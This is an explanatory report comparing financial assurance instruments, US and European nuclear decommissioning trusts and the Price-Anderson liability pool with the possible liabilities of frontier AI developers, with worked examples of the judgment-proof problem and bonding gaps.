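# The largest financial assurances ever posted, compared with the value of frontier AI developers

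## What is financial assurance, and how is the gap measured?

Financial assurance is money, or a third party's promise of money, that a firm arranges in advance so that an obligation can be met even if the firm cannot or will not pay. US regulators require it of landfill operators, shipowners, mining companies and nuclear plant owners, among others. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, found requirements ranging from $500 for a shallow well in Kentucky to $1 billion for an oil tanker in California. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, might also cause a loss larger than they can pay for. How they compare with older industries depends on what counts as assurance and which figure it is divided by.

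### Why regulators ask for the money first

A court judgment can recover only what the debtor still has when payment is due. Boyd notes that environmental claims generally rank no higher than other creditors' claims in US bankruptcy, and that a firm expecting large claims can sell its assets piecemeal or move them overseas beforehand. Contamination may take decades to appear, which gives firms more time to do this. The problem is not limited to very small firms. The chemical manufacturer W.R. Grace filed for bankruptcy in 2001, mainly because of asbestos claims. In a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 40 medium-sized landfill companies, 37 had closure obligations larger than their net worth.

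GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a typical failure in a 2005 report on hazardous waste. A chemical plant in Delaware had two major spills in the 1980s. The rules did not require the plant to post assurance, because it neither treated waste nor stored it for more than 90 days. A later owner went bankrupt in 2002 and abandoned the site, and the EPA expected the cleanup to eventually cost $100 million.

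Some assurance instruments also let a regulator draw the money almost at once, so the firm has to go to court to show that it was not liable, instead of the regulator having to sue for payment. Banks and insurers that put their own capital at risk also have a reason to inspect the firm. This benefit is lost when the firm only guarantees its own payment.

### The instruments

In a trust, an independent trustee holds and invests money for a stated purpose and releases it only on agreed conditions. Escrow is similar but usually simpler, with a neutral party holding a sum until a specified event determines who receives it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on paying to dismantle reactors, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, accepts either if the account is separate from the licensee's assets and outside its administrative control. The licensee may fill the account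 before operation starts or pay in periodically. Paying periodically is easier on the licensee, but the fund may be short if the plant closes early.

A surety bond is a specialist insurer's promise to pay a beneficiary if the firm defaults, after which the insurer recovers the money from the firm. A letter of credit is a similar promise from a bank, and usually runs for a year and renews automatically. Both are closer to credit than to insurance, and Boyd points out that the price of a bond therefore depends mainly on the chance that the firm goes bankrupt. Under an insurance policy, by contrast, the insurer pays claims whether or not the client is solvent, so it has to price the risk of the accident itself. Insurance also has exclusions and time limits. A "claims-made" policy doesn't cover harm that victims report after the policy has ended, even if the cause fell within the period of cover.

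With a parent guarantee, an affiliated company promises to pay. The EPA's rules require the guarantor to pass a financial test, which includes having a tangible net worth of at least $10 million and at least six times the costs covered. Some programmes let the firm itself pass such a test instead, which is called self-bonding in coal mining. Finally, a pool spreads the obligation over many firms. In the coal pool that EHS Daily Advisor describes, participants pay into a common fund that covers the restoration of abandoned sites. Members of the nuclear liability pool mostly owe a retrospective premium, a charge due only after one of them has an accident whose costs exceed its own insurance.

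| Instrument | Where the money is beforehand | Risk to the government, as rated by GAO | Cost to the firm, as rated by GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | With a trustee | Low, if fully funded | High |
| Escrow | With a neutral holder | Not rated | Not rated |
| Letter of credit | With the bank | Low | High |
| Surety bond | With the surety | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Insurance | With the insurer | Varies | Moderate |
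| Parent guarantee | In the parent's business | High | Low |
| Firm's own financial test | In the firm's business | High | Low |
| Pool | In a common fund, or with the members | Not rated | Not rated |

The instruments that cost a firm the least also carry the most risk for the public. For example, a company that passes a financial test one year can fail it the next, and by then it may be unable to buy a safer instrument.

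### The judgment-proof problem

Assurance is needed for compensation, and also because a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. As *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything in either case.

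*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models how limited assets affect an injurer's incentives. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable injurer (one liable whether or not it was careless) minimises x + p(x)·min(y, h). When y is less than h, the second expression understates the cost of an accident, so the injurer takes too little care and may also enter an activity it should have avoided.

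Suppose a firm has $10 billion in reachable assets, the amount that people with a claim for harm could collect after secured creditors and others with priority are paid. Its activity has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $1 billion to society. The firm's own expected payment would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to the firm. If it costs $300 million, a firm that considers only its liability will reject it.

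The firm will not solve this by insuring itself voluntarily, because full insurance at a fair price would cost $2 billion, and nine-tenths of that would cover losses the firm could never have paid itself. A negligence rule helps somewhat. If courts treat the precaution as the legal standard of care, taking it removes all the firm's liability. That makes the precaution worth $0.2 billion to the firm, only a fifth of its value to society.

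If a regulator required a $50 billion bond, the effect would depend on whose money backed it. The figures below assume that a third party charges a fair price for its cover and does not collect from the firm ahead of the victims.

| Arrangement | Available to victims | Value of the precaution to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $10 billion | $0.10 billion |
| $50 billion of new shareholders' money in a trust | $60 billion | $0.60 billion |
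| $50 billion of third-party cover, with a price that reflects precautions | About $59 billion | About $0.59 billion |
| The same cover at a fixed price | About $59 billion | About $0.09 billion |

With the trust, the owners have $60 billion to lose, so cutting the probability by one percentage point saves them an expected $0.6 billion. Under third-party cover, the firm still has only its own $10 billion at stake, less the premium, so the incentive has to come from the premium. A provider that can see the precaution should charge $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion. If the provider cannot see it, the premium stays at $1 billion, the firm has $9 billion left to lose, and it has slightly less reason to take care than with no bond at all. Shavell reaches the same conclusion in general form, and finds that requiring assets may be better than requiring insurance when insurers cannot observe care.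 This is a concern for AI because an outsider may find it much harder to verify how carefully a developer tests a model than to check whether a factory has installed a valve.

If the assurance is a surety bond, the surety has a right to recover from the firm, so it and the victims may both have claims on the same $10 billion. Victims would then receive between $50 billion and $60 billion, depending on whose claims are paid first.

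A serious objection to bonds of this size is that they can prevent activities whose benefits exceed their expected harm. A firm with $10 billion cannot post $50 billion unless investors supply the money, and if they refuse, the requirement amounts to a ban. With the precaution in place, the expected harm is only $1 billion, so an activity with benefits of, say, $5 billion would be worth having. This is why the best asset requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm.

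Boyd cites empirical support for the theory from Ringleb and Wiggins, who compared the number of small US corporations in 1967, before strict liability was routine, with the number in 1980, and attributed a 20% increase to firms avoiding liability. Much else changed in those years, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers the evidence for the effect strong, but cites only Ringleb and Wiggins and one later study, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). He also takes Boomhower's study to show that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. He adds that the model leaves out competition, firms' wish to survive and the psychology of the people who run them.

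In AI, the ratio of assets to possible harm matters more than the size of the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to young companies selling automated legal help, which can reach thousands of users cheaply but could not pay for a systematic error. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether frontier developers could absorb a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. He judged the largest listed technology groups safe and many of the start-ups plausibly judgment-proof. His figures for these companies date from mid-2025 and are now badly out of date. A firm that can survive a $20 billion judgment may still be judgment-proof against one of $100 billion.

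### What belongs in a list of the largest

The instruments above are either posted security or callable cover. Posted security, such as a trust or an escrow account, is already funded and outside the firm's control. Callable cover is a binding promise to pay after an event, and includes insurance, surety bonds, letters of credit, guarantees and retrospective premiums. Callable cover can become posted security. Under the NRC rule, if a surety gives notice of cancellation and the reactor owner finds no acceptable replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust.

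Financial assurance differs from an after-the-event payment, which a firm makes once harm has happened, with nothing set aside beforehand. BP's payments after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill are the best-known case. Ranking after-the-event payments alongside the nuclear decommissioning trusts and the nuclear liability pool would be misleading, because the list would include only firms that turned out to be rich enough to pay and omit the failures, where victims collected little. BP's payments show what one large company could afford, but they don't guarantee that the next company could do the same.

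Official totals can also conflate different kinds of assurance. EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reports that US regulators held about $10.2 billion in assurance for restoring coal mines. This total includes surety bonds, collateral and self-bonds. Collateral includes cash, which is posted, and letters of credit, which are callable. Self-bonds are the mine operators' own promises, so they add nothing when an operator fails. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing them.

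The coal figure is also an industry total, and bonds for one mine do not pay for another. Similarly, each of a hundred separate reactor trusts covers only its own reactor. An industry total is available for a single event only if the members have agreed to pay for one another, as in a pool. One developer is therefore best compared with one firm's assurance, and the whole AI industry with an industry total.

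The purpose of an assurance matters as much as who owns the money. Boyd distinguishes assurance that works as a bond, for a known future task, from assurance that works as insurance, for an uncertain liability. A landfill needs both, because its operator will certainly have to cap and monitor the site and might also contaminate the groundwater. For the cap, the right amount is the estimated cost, and the fund can grow over the site's life. An accident, however, could happen in the first year or never, and no one can estimate its cost well. A nuclear decommissioning trust covers a known future task, so it shows that an industry can accumulate a great deal of money outside its own control, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone would provide the same amount against an AI accident.

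### The formulas

Three calculations connect past assurances to AI developers.

Precedent ratio = past assurance ÷ a developer's valuation, cash or yearly capital spending

Bonding gap = loss − posted security − callable cover

Remaining shortfall = loss − posted security − callable cover − reachable assets

The last two are zero when the available money exceeds the loss. In the worked example with a $50 billion trust, the bonding gap is $50 billion and the remaining shortfall is $40 billion.

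The precedent ratio gives a sense of scale, but its meaning depends on the denominator. For a hypothetical developer with a valuation of $1 trillion, cash of $50 billion and capital spending of $40 billion a year, a past assurance of $20 billion equals 2% of the valuation, 40% of the cash and half a year's capital spending. Valuation is the price investors put on all of a company's shares, not money the company holds, and it would probably fall just after a disaster. The developer does hold its cash, but may owe much of that money under non-cancellable commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity whether or not the developer uses it. None of the three ratios shows how much assurance a given risk requires.

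The bonding gap measures how much victims would depend on the developer's own finances, and the remaining shortfall measures how much of the loss would fall on victims or taxpayers. Only assurance that would pay for the loss in question counts, so a trust for dismantling a site is excluded. Reachable assets must exclude money already counted as posted and anything a surety would recover from the developer. Callable cover is counted at face value, although an insurer may dispute the claim.

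Neither formula includes a probability, but multiplying the remaining shortfall by the reduction in risk gives the part of the precaution's value that the firm ignores. With a $40 billion shortfall and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, the firm with the trust still ignores $0.4 billion of the precaution's $1 billion value.

Sums from different years must be converted to a common price level, usually by multiplying the old amount by the chosen year's price index and dividing by the original year's. If payments stretched over a decade, each instalment is converted separately. A general consumer index shows what the money would buy, but the cost of a particular obligation may rise much faster. The NRC rule sets a minimum of $105 million for a large pressurised-water reactor in January 1986 dollars, and multiplies it by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B track the costs of labour,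 energy and waste burial. If labour costs had tripled, energy costs doubled and burial costs risen tenfold, the factor would be 4.41 and the minimum about $463 million. Inflation weakens rules that have no such adjustment. When GAO examined the EPA's financial test in 2005, its $10 million net-worth threshold had not changed since 1982.

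## How much money is held in nuclear decommissioning trusts?

At the end of 2024, US reactor owners had about $95.5 billion in decommissioning trusts. This money pays for taking a plant out of service and removing enough radioactive material for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to end the plant's licence. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026) gives about $84 billion for 94 operating reactors and $11.5 billion for 23 in decommissioning.

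Callan (2025), an investment consultancy that studies the trusts, gives $100 billion for the same year. The two totals differ by less than 5%, and neither source explains the difference. Callan's is higher even though it covers fewer reactors, with only 14 of the closed ones. Callan may have included more of the money that some owners save for managing spent fuel and restoring the site, which the NRC does not count as decommissioning.

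### How owners build up a trust

The NRC sets a minimum amount of decommissioning funding for each reactor, based on its type and the heat it produces. In 1986 dollars, the minimum is $105 million for a pressurised-water reactor that produces at least 3,400 megawatts of heat and $135 million for a boiling-water reactor of that size. For a smaller reactor producing P megawatts, the minimum in millions of dollars is 75 + 0.0088P if it is a pressurised-water reactor and 104 + 0.009P if it is a boiling-water reactor. The minimum for a 2,500-megawatt pressurised-water reactor is therefore $97 million.

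Owners then apply the yearly cost adjustment, which varies by region and disposal site. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists end-of-2024 minimums of $559 million for each reactor at Braidwood in Illinois, 5.3 times the 1986 amount, and $416 million for each reactor at Comanche Peak in Texas, 4.0 times the 1986 amount.

The NRC's staff say that the minimum covers the bulk of the actual cost of decommissioning, but not all of it. An owner may instead use a site-specific estimate, provided it is at least the minimum. These estimates can be much higher. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the site-specific estimate for unit 1 is $921 million, while the formula gives $550 million for unit 2. Callan found site-specific estimates totalling over $65 billion, compared with $33 billion under the formula.

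The NRC allows an owner to rely on periodic payments alone to fund decommissioning only if it can recover the full cost through regulated electricity rates or a charge that customers cannot avoid. Other companies can also pay in gradually, but they must add a guarantee so that the whole amount is assured. A federal agency that owns a reactor need only state that it will obtain the funds when necessary. Owners may also count future investment earnings, normally up to 2% a year above inflation.

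The NRC also bars companies that are not regulated utilities from managing the fund themselves or choosing its individual investments, although they may run a fund that only tracks a market index. Their trusts cannot buy shares or bonds of the owner or any other nuclear operator, except indirectly through broader funds. Without this restriction, a trust could lose much of its value just as its owner got into financial trouble. For both kinds of company, most withdrawals before decommissioning starts require 30 working days' notice to the NRC, which can object.

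Owners of operating reactors report to the NRC every two years, by 31 March, on how much they need for decommissioning, how much they have saved, when they will pay in the rest, and what growth in costs and investments they have assumed. The reports become annual when a plant is within five years of closing, its owner is involved in a merger, or decommissioning has begun.

If a report shows a shortfall at an operating reactor, the owner has until the next report to correct it. The owner can pay in more money or obtain a parent guarantee, but growth in the fund's investments also counts, so a rising stock market may close the gap without any new contribution. The rule is stricter for closed reactors, whose owners must provide extra assurance if the balance, with earnings of up to 2% above inflation, does not cover the remaining cost. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table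 2* lists Fermi 1 in Michigan with $3.1 million in its trust and $27.5 million of work left. DTE Energy has covered the difference with a $35 million guarantee. Some of the balances listed for closed reactors may include guarantees and surety bonds, so the $11.5 billion may not all be posted security.

In the 2025 review, NRC staff found no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors, and found that all 23 closed reactors had enough money or additional assurance. These findings depend partly on future fund growth. The trust for Beaver Valley 1 should reach $415 million by the time the reactor closes in 2036, less than half of the site's estimated decommissioning cost of $921 million. If the fund earned 2% above inflation and paid nothing out, it would take another 40 years to reach the full amount. The NRC can accept this because owners have up to 60 years to complete decommissioning.

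### How closely the NRC checks the spending

Inspectors found four cases in 2023 and 2024 in which trust money had gone to activities unrelated to decommissioning. The sums were $57,000 at Palisades, $84,000 at Pilgrim, $62,000 at Oyster Creek and $63,000 at Indian Point. Holtec was the decommissioning company at all four plants. These cases partly prompted the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) to have the accounting firm Crowe assess how the NRC oversees the trusts.

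The $266,000 total is tiny compared with the $11.5 billion in the trusts of closed reactors, but it includes only what inspectors noticed during routine visits. Crowe found that these inspectors had no financial background or training. The NRC's financial staff mainly check that each trust has enough money, not what the owner spent it on. Operating plants report how much they withdrew during the year but not specifically what they used it for. The NRC has a spot-check programme but rarely uses it. Staff also believed that only one site's licence required advance notice of withdrawals, when two did.

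Crowe compared estimated and actual spending in 62 annual reports from plants in decommissioning. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49 of them, and the owner gave no explanation in 11 of those. Seven of the 11 were over by at least 25%, the level at which the NRC typically investigates. Crowe still judged the oversight adequate overall, and nothing in its assessment suggests large losses. The oversight is weaker for withdrawals, because the NRC knows much more about the trusts' balances than about how owners spend the money they take out.

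### From $24 million to $2.5 billion

The average operating reactor has about $0.9 billion in its trust, but the range is very wide.

| Reactor | Years to expected shutdown, from January 2025 | Balance, end of 2024 | Projected balance at shutdown | NRC minimum or site estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 4, Georgia | 38 | $24 million | $1,052 million | $549 million |
| Watts Bar 2, Tennessee | 30 | $177 million | $825 million | $549 million |
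| Beaver Valley 1, Pennsylvania | 11 | $360 million | $415 million | $921 million (site) |
| Braidwood 1, Illinois | 21 | $498 million | $770 million | $559 million |
| Palo Verde 3, Arizona | 22 | $1,646 million | $2,602 million | $570 million |
| Diablo Canyon 2, California | Under 1 | $2,523 million | $2,557 million | $1,287 million (site) |

All projections and costs are in 2024 dollars. Age explains much of the difference between the extremes. Vogtle 4 had just joined the NRC's list of operating reactors, and its trust held less than 5% of the minimum. At 2% above inflation, its $24 million would grow to only about $52 million over 38 years, so nearly all of the projected $1,052 million must come from future contributions and the earnings on them. The Diablo Canyon 2 trust already held almost twice the estimated cost of removing the plant's radioactive material.

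### The largest fund for one company

Constellation Energy (2026), which has the largest US nuclear fleet, reported $20.5 billion in its decommissioning trusts at 30 June 2026, up from $19.3 billion six months earlier. In the NRC's figures for the end of 2024, the trusts for the 21 reactors the company operates total $16.2 billion, or about $17.5 billion with its three closed reactors at Dresden, Peach Bottom and Three Mile Island. These figures are consistent with Constellation's, though they may include co-owners' shares at some plants.

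The French state-owned electricity company EDF held "dedicated assets" worth €44.6 billion on 30 June 2026, according to its *Half year results financial report 2026*. That is about $53 billion at the exchange rate of a dollar bond EDF issued that April. French regulations require EDF to build up this portfolio for its long-term nuclear obligations, which include radioactive waste as well as dismantling. It is the largest single-company fund among those compared here.

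| Fund | Date | Balance | In dollars | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF's dedicated assets, France | June 2026 | €44.6 billion | About $53 billion | EDF |
| KENFO, Germany | Undated | €24 billion | About $29 billion | A public foundation |
| Nuclear Liabilities Fund, UK | March 2025 | £20.7 billion | About $28 billion | A company acting for a public trust |
| Constellation Energy's trusts, US | June 2026 | $20.5 billion | $20.5 billion | Trustees and outside managers |

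EDF's portfolio is not quite posted security, because it remains on EDF's own balance sheet and EDF manages it. It includes a stake in the company that owns the French electricity transmission grid, which would be hard to sell quickly. In the first half of 2026, EDF also sold some of the group's property to the portfolio at market value. EDF was in effect both buyer and seller, although an independent trustee might have agreed to the same purchase.

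The UK fund is more independent of the operator. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025) describes a fund for eight power stations that EDF's British subsidiary operates, so the fund also serves one company. But the government supplied much of the money, adding £5.07 billion in 2020 and £5.61 billion in 2022, about half of the current balance in total. Nuclear Engineering International's *Closing the circle* reports that £16.6 billion of the fund is held in the National Loans Fund, a UK government account. Taxpayers also guarantee any shortfall. The UK fund is therefore little evidence of how much a private company could set aside, and Constellation's trusts are a better precedent, even though they are smaller.

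Germany's fund, KENFO, pays for radioactive waste disposal for the country's whole nuclear industry. In 2017 the nuclear operators paid it around €24.1 billion, and in return the federal government took over their obligation to pay for disposal. The operators must still dismantle their plants at their own expense. Net Zero Investor's *Germany's nuclear legacy* reports that disposal may cost as much as €130 billion by the end of the century. KENFO has no plans to take in further money, so it has to earn the difference over many decades. If it falls short, the public will have to cover the rest.

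### Why the funds grew so large

These funds had a long time to grow. The NRC introduced its funding requirements in 1988, and the UK fund started with £223 million in 1996. Many US owners could also pass the cost on to electricity customers through regulated rates. The owner of a reactor that runs for 40 years or more can collect a small amount from each customer every year. Regulators have reason to approve the charge because the plant will certainly need dismantling.

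Recent growth, however, has come almost entirely from investments. The trusts of operating US reactors grew from about $67 billion at the end of 2022 to $84 billion two years later, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 58%. Callan found that US utilities contributed only $163 million in 2024, less than 0.2% of the money already in their trusts. Constellation's trusts grew by about $1.2 billion over six months in 2026, while the company bought only $174 million more in investments than it sold.

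EDF's portfolio has earned an average of 6.2% a year since the start of 2004, enough to turn €1 into nearly €4 by mid-2026. The company did not have to contribute anything in 2025 or 2026. In the first half of 2026 it withdrew €358 million to pay for nuclear work, and the portfolio still grew by €2.1 billion.

Falling markets can also shrink the trusts. The median investor-owned trust in Callan's study has 64% of its money in shares. If share prices fell by 30% and its other investments kept their value, it would lose about a fifth of its balance. Across all owners, the trusts covered only 82.5% of estimated costs in 2022, before gains brought them close to 100% in 2024. Those of public power utilities, which hold fewer shares, were still at 76.4%. A decommissioning fund can usually wait for prices to recover, but a fund for accidents might have to sell during a crash.

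### Why they are a weak model for accident cover

EDF's decommissioning fund depends on investment growth over time. EDF reports that the fund's assets cover 112.6% of the obligations they are meant to pay for, which it values at €39.6 billion. That figure is a present value, the amount EDF would need today if the money earned 2.7% a year above inflation until each bill came due. At this rate, a €100 bill due in 50 years counts as €26. Without this discount, the same work would cost about €83 billion at today's prices, excluding a small item for the reactors' final fuel loads. The fund would cover just over half of that if it were all due now.

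This is reasonable for work that will take decades, but people harmed in an accident need compensation soon afterwards. An accident may also happen before the fund has grown. Three Mile Island 2 partly melted down in 1979, about three months after entering commercial service. If a reactor with a trust like Vogtle 4's had such an accident, the trust would contain a few per cent of the cost of an ordinary decommissioning, and the reactor would stop earning the revenue meant to fill the trust. At the end of 2024, 45 years after the accident, Three Mile Island 2 still needed an estimated $843 million of decommissioning work, and $795 million was available to pay for it.

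US trusts would not compensate victims in any case. The NRC restricts them to decommissioning costs, so accident claims depend on separate liability cover.

The NRC's formula for decommissioning costs can give a much lower figure than a site's own estimate, as at Beaver Valley, but owners have decades to make up the shortfall. The owner of an accident fund, by contrast, could not know whether it had saved enough until the accident happened.

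Gradual saving could still help cover accidents if a third party guaranteed the shortfall in the early years, much as the NRC requires of companies that cannot rely on regulated rates. But the guarantor would at first be responsible for almost the entire loss, so very large callable cover would still be necessary.

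## How much would pooled liability schemes pay after one accident?

US reactor owners have far more accident cover than any private insurer will sell them, because they have agreed to pay for one another's accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957, one accident at a large reactor would make about $15.5 billion available to victims, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. This is all callable cover, with insurers paying the first $500 million and reactor owners across the country paying the rest over about seven years. California has a fund of similar size for wildfires caused by electric utilities, but it already holds much of its money.

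### How the Price-Anderson cover adds up

The owner of each US site with a large reactor must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more harm than that, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, up to a retrospective premium of $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that claims may exceed both the insurance and these premiums, owners can also owe a surcharge of up to 5% of the premium. The sum below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

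| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | One policy | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Total before surcharge | | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.901 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total with surcharge | | $16.26 billion |

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors: the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California still in the pool. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) leaves out San Onofre, so it gives $15.35 billion before the surcharge. Each reactor that joins or leaves changes the total by about 1%. Palisades in Michigan, which Holtec is trying to bring back from permanent shutdown, had not restarted by July 2026, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades*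 (2026).

Congress set the premium at $95.8 million per reactor in 2005 and told the NRC to adjust it for inflation at least once every five years. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) made the latest adjustment, raising the premium from $131.1 million to $158.0 million. The rule cites a 24.4% rise in consumer prices, but the premium rose by only 20.6%, which matches the rise in the price index since May 2018, the month used for the previous adjustment. The 24.4% is therefore probably a mistake in the text. The Nuclear Energy Agency was still using the 2023 amount in February 2026, and the next adjustment should come in 2028.

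Small new reactors may add less to the pool than the same number of large ones. A plant made up of several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts counts as one reactor if its total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant would therefore together owe at most $165.9 million including the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the second layer. Their owners buy a smaller insurance policy, and the federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million.

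### How quickly the money would arrive

No account holds the second layer's money, which the NRC puts at about $15 billion. Reactor owners would pay in instalments after an accident, because the law limits the premium to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. For 95 reactors, that is about $2.35 billion a year.

At that rate, the full premium would take 6.4 years to collect. If the first instalment were collected in the first year, victims could receive up to $2.8 billion that year, including the site insurance. The running total would reach $7.5 billion in the third year and $15.5 billion only in the seventh.

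The government can shorten the wait by advancing money. *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the NRC to seek an advance if the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims. The NRC can ask Congress for the money or borrow from the Treasury up to the amount Congress has approved, and later premiums repay the advance with interest. Prompt payment would therefore depend on Congress acting soon after the accident.

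The NRC must also guarantee the premiums if it appears that owners will not pay on time. It can then recover the money from the defaulting owner. The guarantee agreement may give it a claim on the plant and its revenue and let it revoke the owner's licence. The guarantee makes the cover stronger than private promises, but leaves taxpayers with some of the risk that an owner defaults.

A 2020 analysis concluded that the reactor owners it examined could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. The analysis appears in the draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, which is attached to Chairman Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021). Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The current limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range, so Congress could probably raise it somewhat, but not several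 times over.

Constellation Energy, the largest owner, would owe $519 million a year and $3.3 billion in total if it had to pay for all 21 reactors it operates, although co-owners might pay part of this. The NRC can reduce an owner's yearly payment if it would cause undue hardship, but the owner must pay the difference later with interest.

For a single AI developer, that $3.3 billion is a better comparison than the pool's $15 billion, which 95 reactors share. If a proposed AI version of Price-Anderson split the same $15 billion equally among only five companies, each would owe $3 billion.

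### What the industry received in return

Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover in 1957, and companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could ruin them. Congress added $500 million of federal indemnity and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million, which is about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premiums, which gradually replaced the federal indemnity. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, private cover exceeded $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended.

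Since then, the limit on liability has equalled the total that the insurance and the premiums provide, which was $13.4 billion in October 2020. Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities have a higher limit, $16.6 billion, but the federal government would ultimately pay their claims, so that figure is not evidence of what an industry can promise.

The bargain also helps victims in some ways. The reactor owner takes on all liability for an accident, including any that would otherwise fall on a supplier. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences. Victims then have to prove only that they suffered harm, what it cost and that the radioactive material caused it, without showing that anyone was at fault. But they depend heavily on the scheme, because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

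Reactor owners have no legal obligation to pay claims above the limit. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president must send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan within 90 days. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action is "determined to be necessary" for full and prompt compensation. Congress could tax reactor owners to fund this, but the Act does not specify a source of money or guarantee any amount, so the commitment is not callable cover.

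Victims might face rationing well before the limit. Once payments reach 15% of the available funds, or roughly $2.3 billion, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among claims before any more money is paid.

In March 2024 Congress extended the scheme for new reactors from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. Existing reactors would have kept their protection for as long as they operated. The NRC's draft report had recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as old plants closed and new designs appeared. The industry still regards the limit as a condition for building more reactors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes the extension as "considered crucial" for new reactors.

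### What the scheme has paid, and what it might have to pay

No accident has triggered the second layer. From 1957 through 2018, nuclear insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses on 243 alleged incidents, according to the draft that Hanson approved. Some of those claims came under policies that Price-Anderson does not require.

The largest case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers had $140 million of cover available according to the NRC's backgrounder, or $160 million according to the draft report. They paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. Insurance adjusters quickly began advancing living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. Insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

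Three Mile Island shows that the first layer can cover an accident that releases little radiation, but it provides no evidence about how well the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion or whether Congress would advance the money in time.

A severe accident could cost much more. The draft report collected estimates that reactor owners made when applying to renew their licences. For the most extreme accident each owner modelled, economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The pool could pay the lowest of these in full. It would pay 29% of the highest, even with the surcharge, leaving a bonding gap of $40.5 billion. The remaining shortfall would be the same, because the liability limit prevents victims from collecting the difference from the owner's other assets.

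The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, was larger still. The draft report puts the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, which seems to include cleaning up the plant. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar US accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, because owners would owe a separate set of premiums for each of the three reactors. That would cover about half of the $90 billion, but owners would owe almost $500 million for each reactor in the pool, perhaps over many years.

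### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics call the liability limit an unjustified subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares reactor owners the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers very little and gives victims more certain compensation than an ordinary lawsuit would.

Although the cost has been low so far, protection against very rare accidents is valuable to the industry even in years when none happen. A rough calculation gives a sense of its value. The draft report gives a probability of 0.05 over ten years for an accident that damages a reactor core, apparently for the whole US industry. If one in ten such accidents caused the $56.8 billion loss, the expected loss above the limit would be about $20 million a year, or $0.2 million per reactor. If the accident instead involved three reactors and caused $200 billion of damage,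 the expected loss above the limit would be about $76 million a year, or $0.8 million per reactor.

For comparison, the average single-reactor site paid $1.1 million for its liability insurance in 2025. The limit could therefore be worth nearly as much to owners as the insurance they now buy. It might be worth far more, because insurers would charge extra for keeping tens of billions of dollars available against a rare event. Nobody knows how much extra, since private insurers offer no more than $500 million. The result also depends heavily on the illustrative assumption that one core-damage accident in ten is catastrophic.

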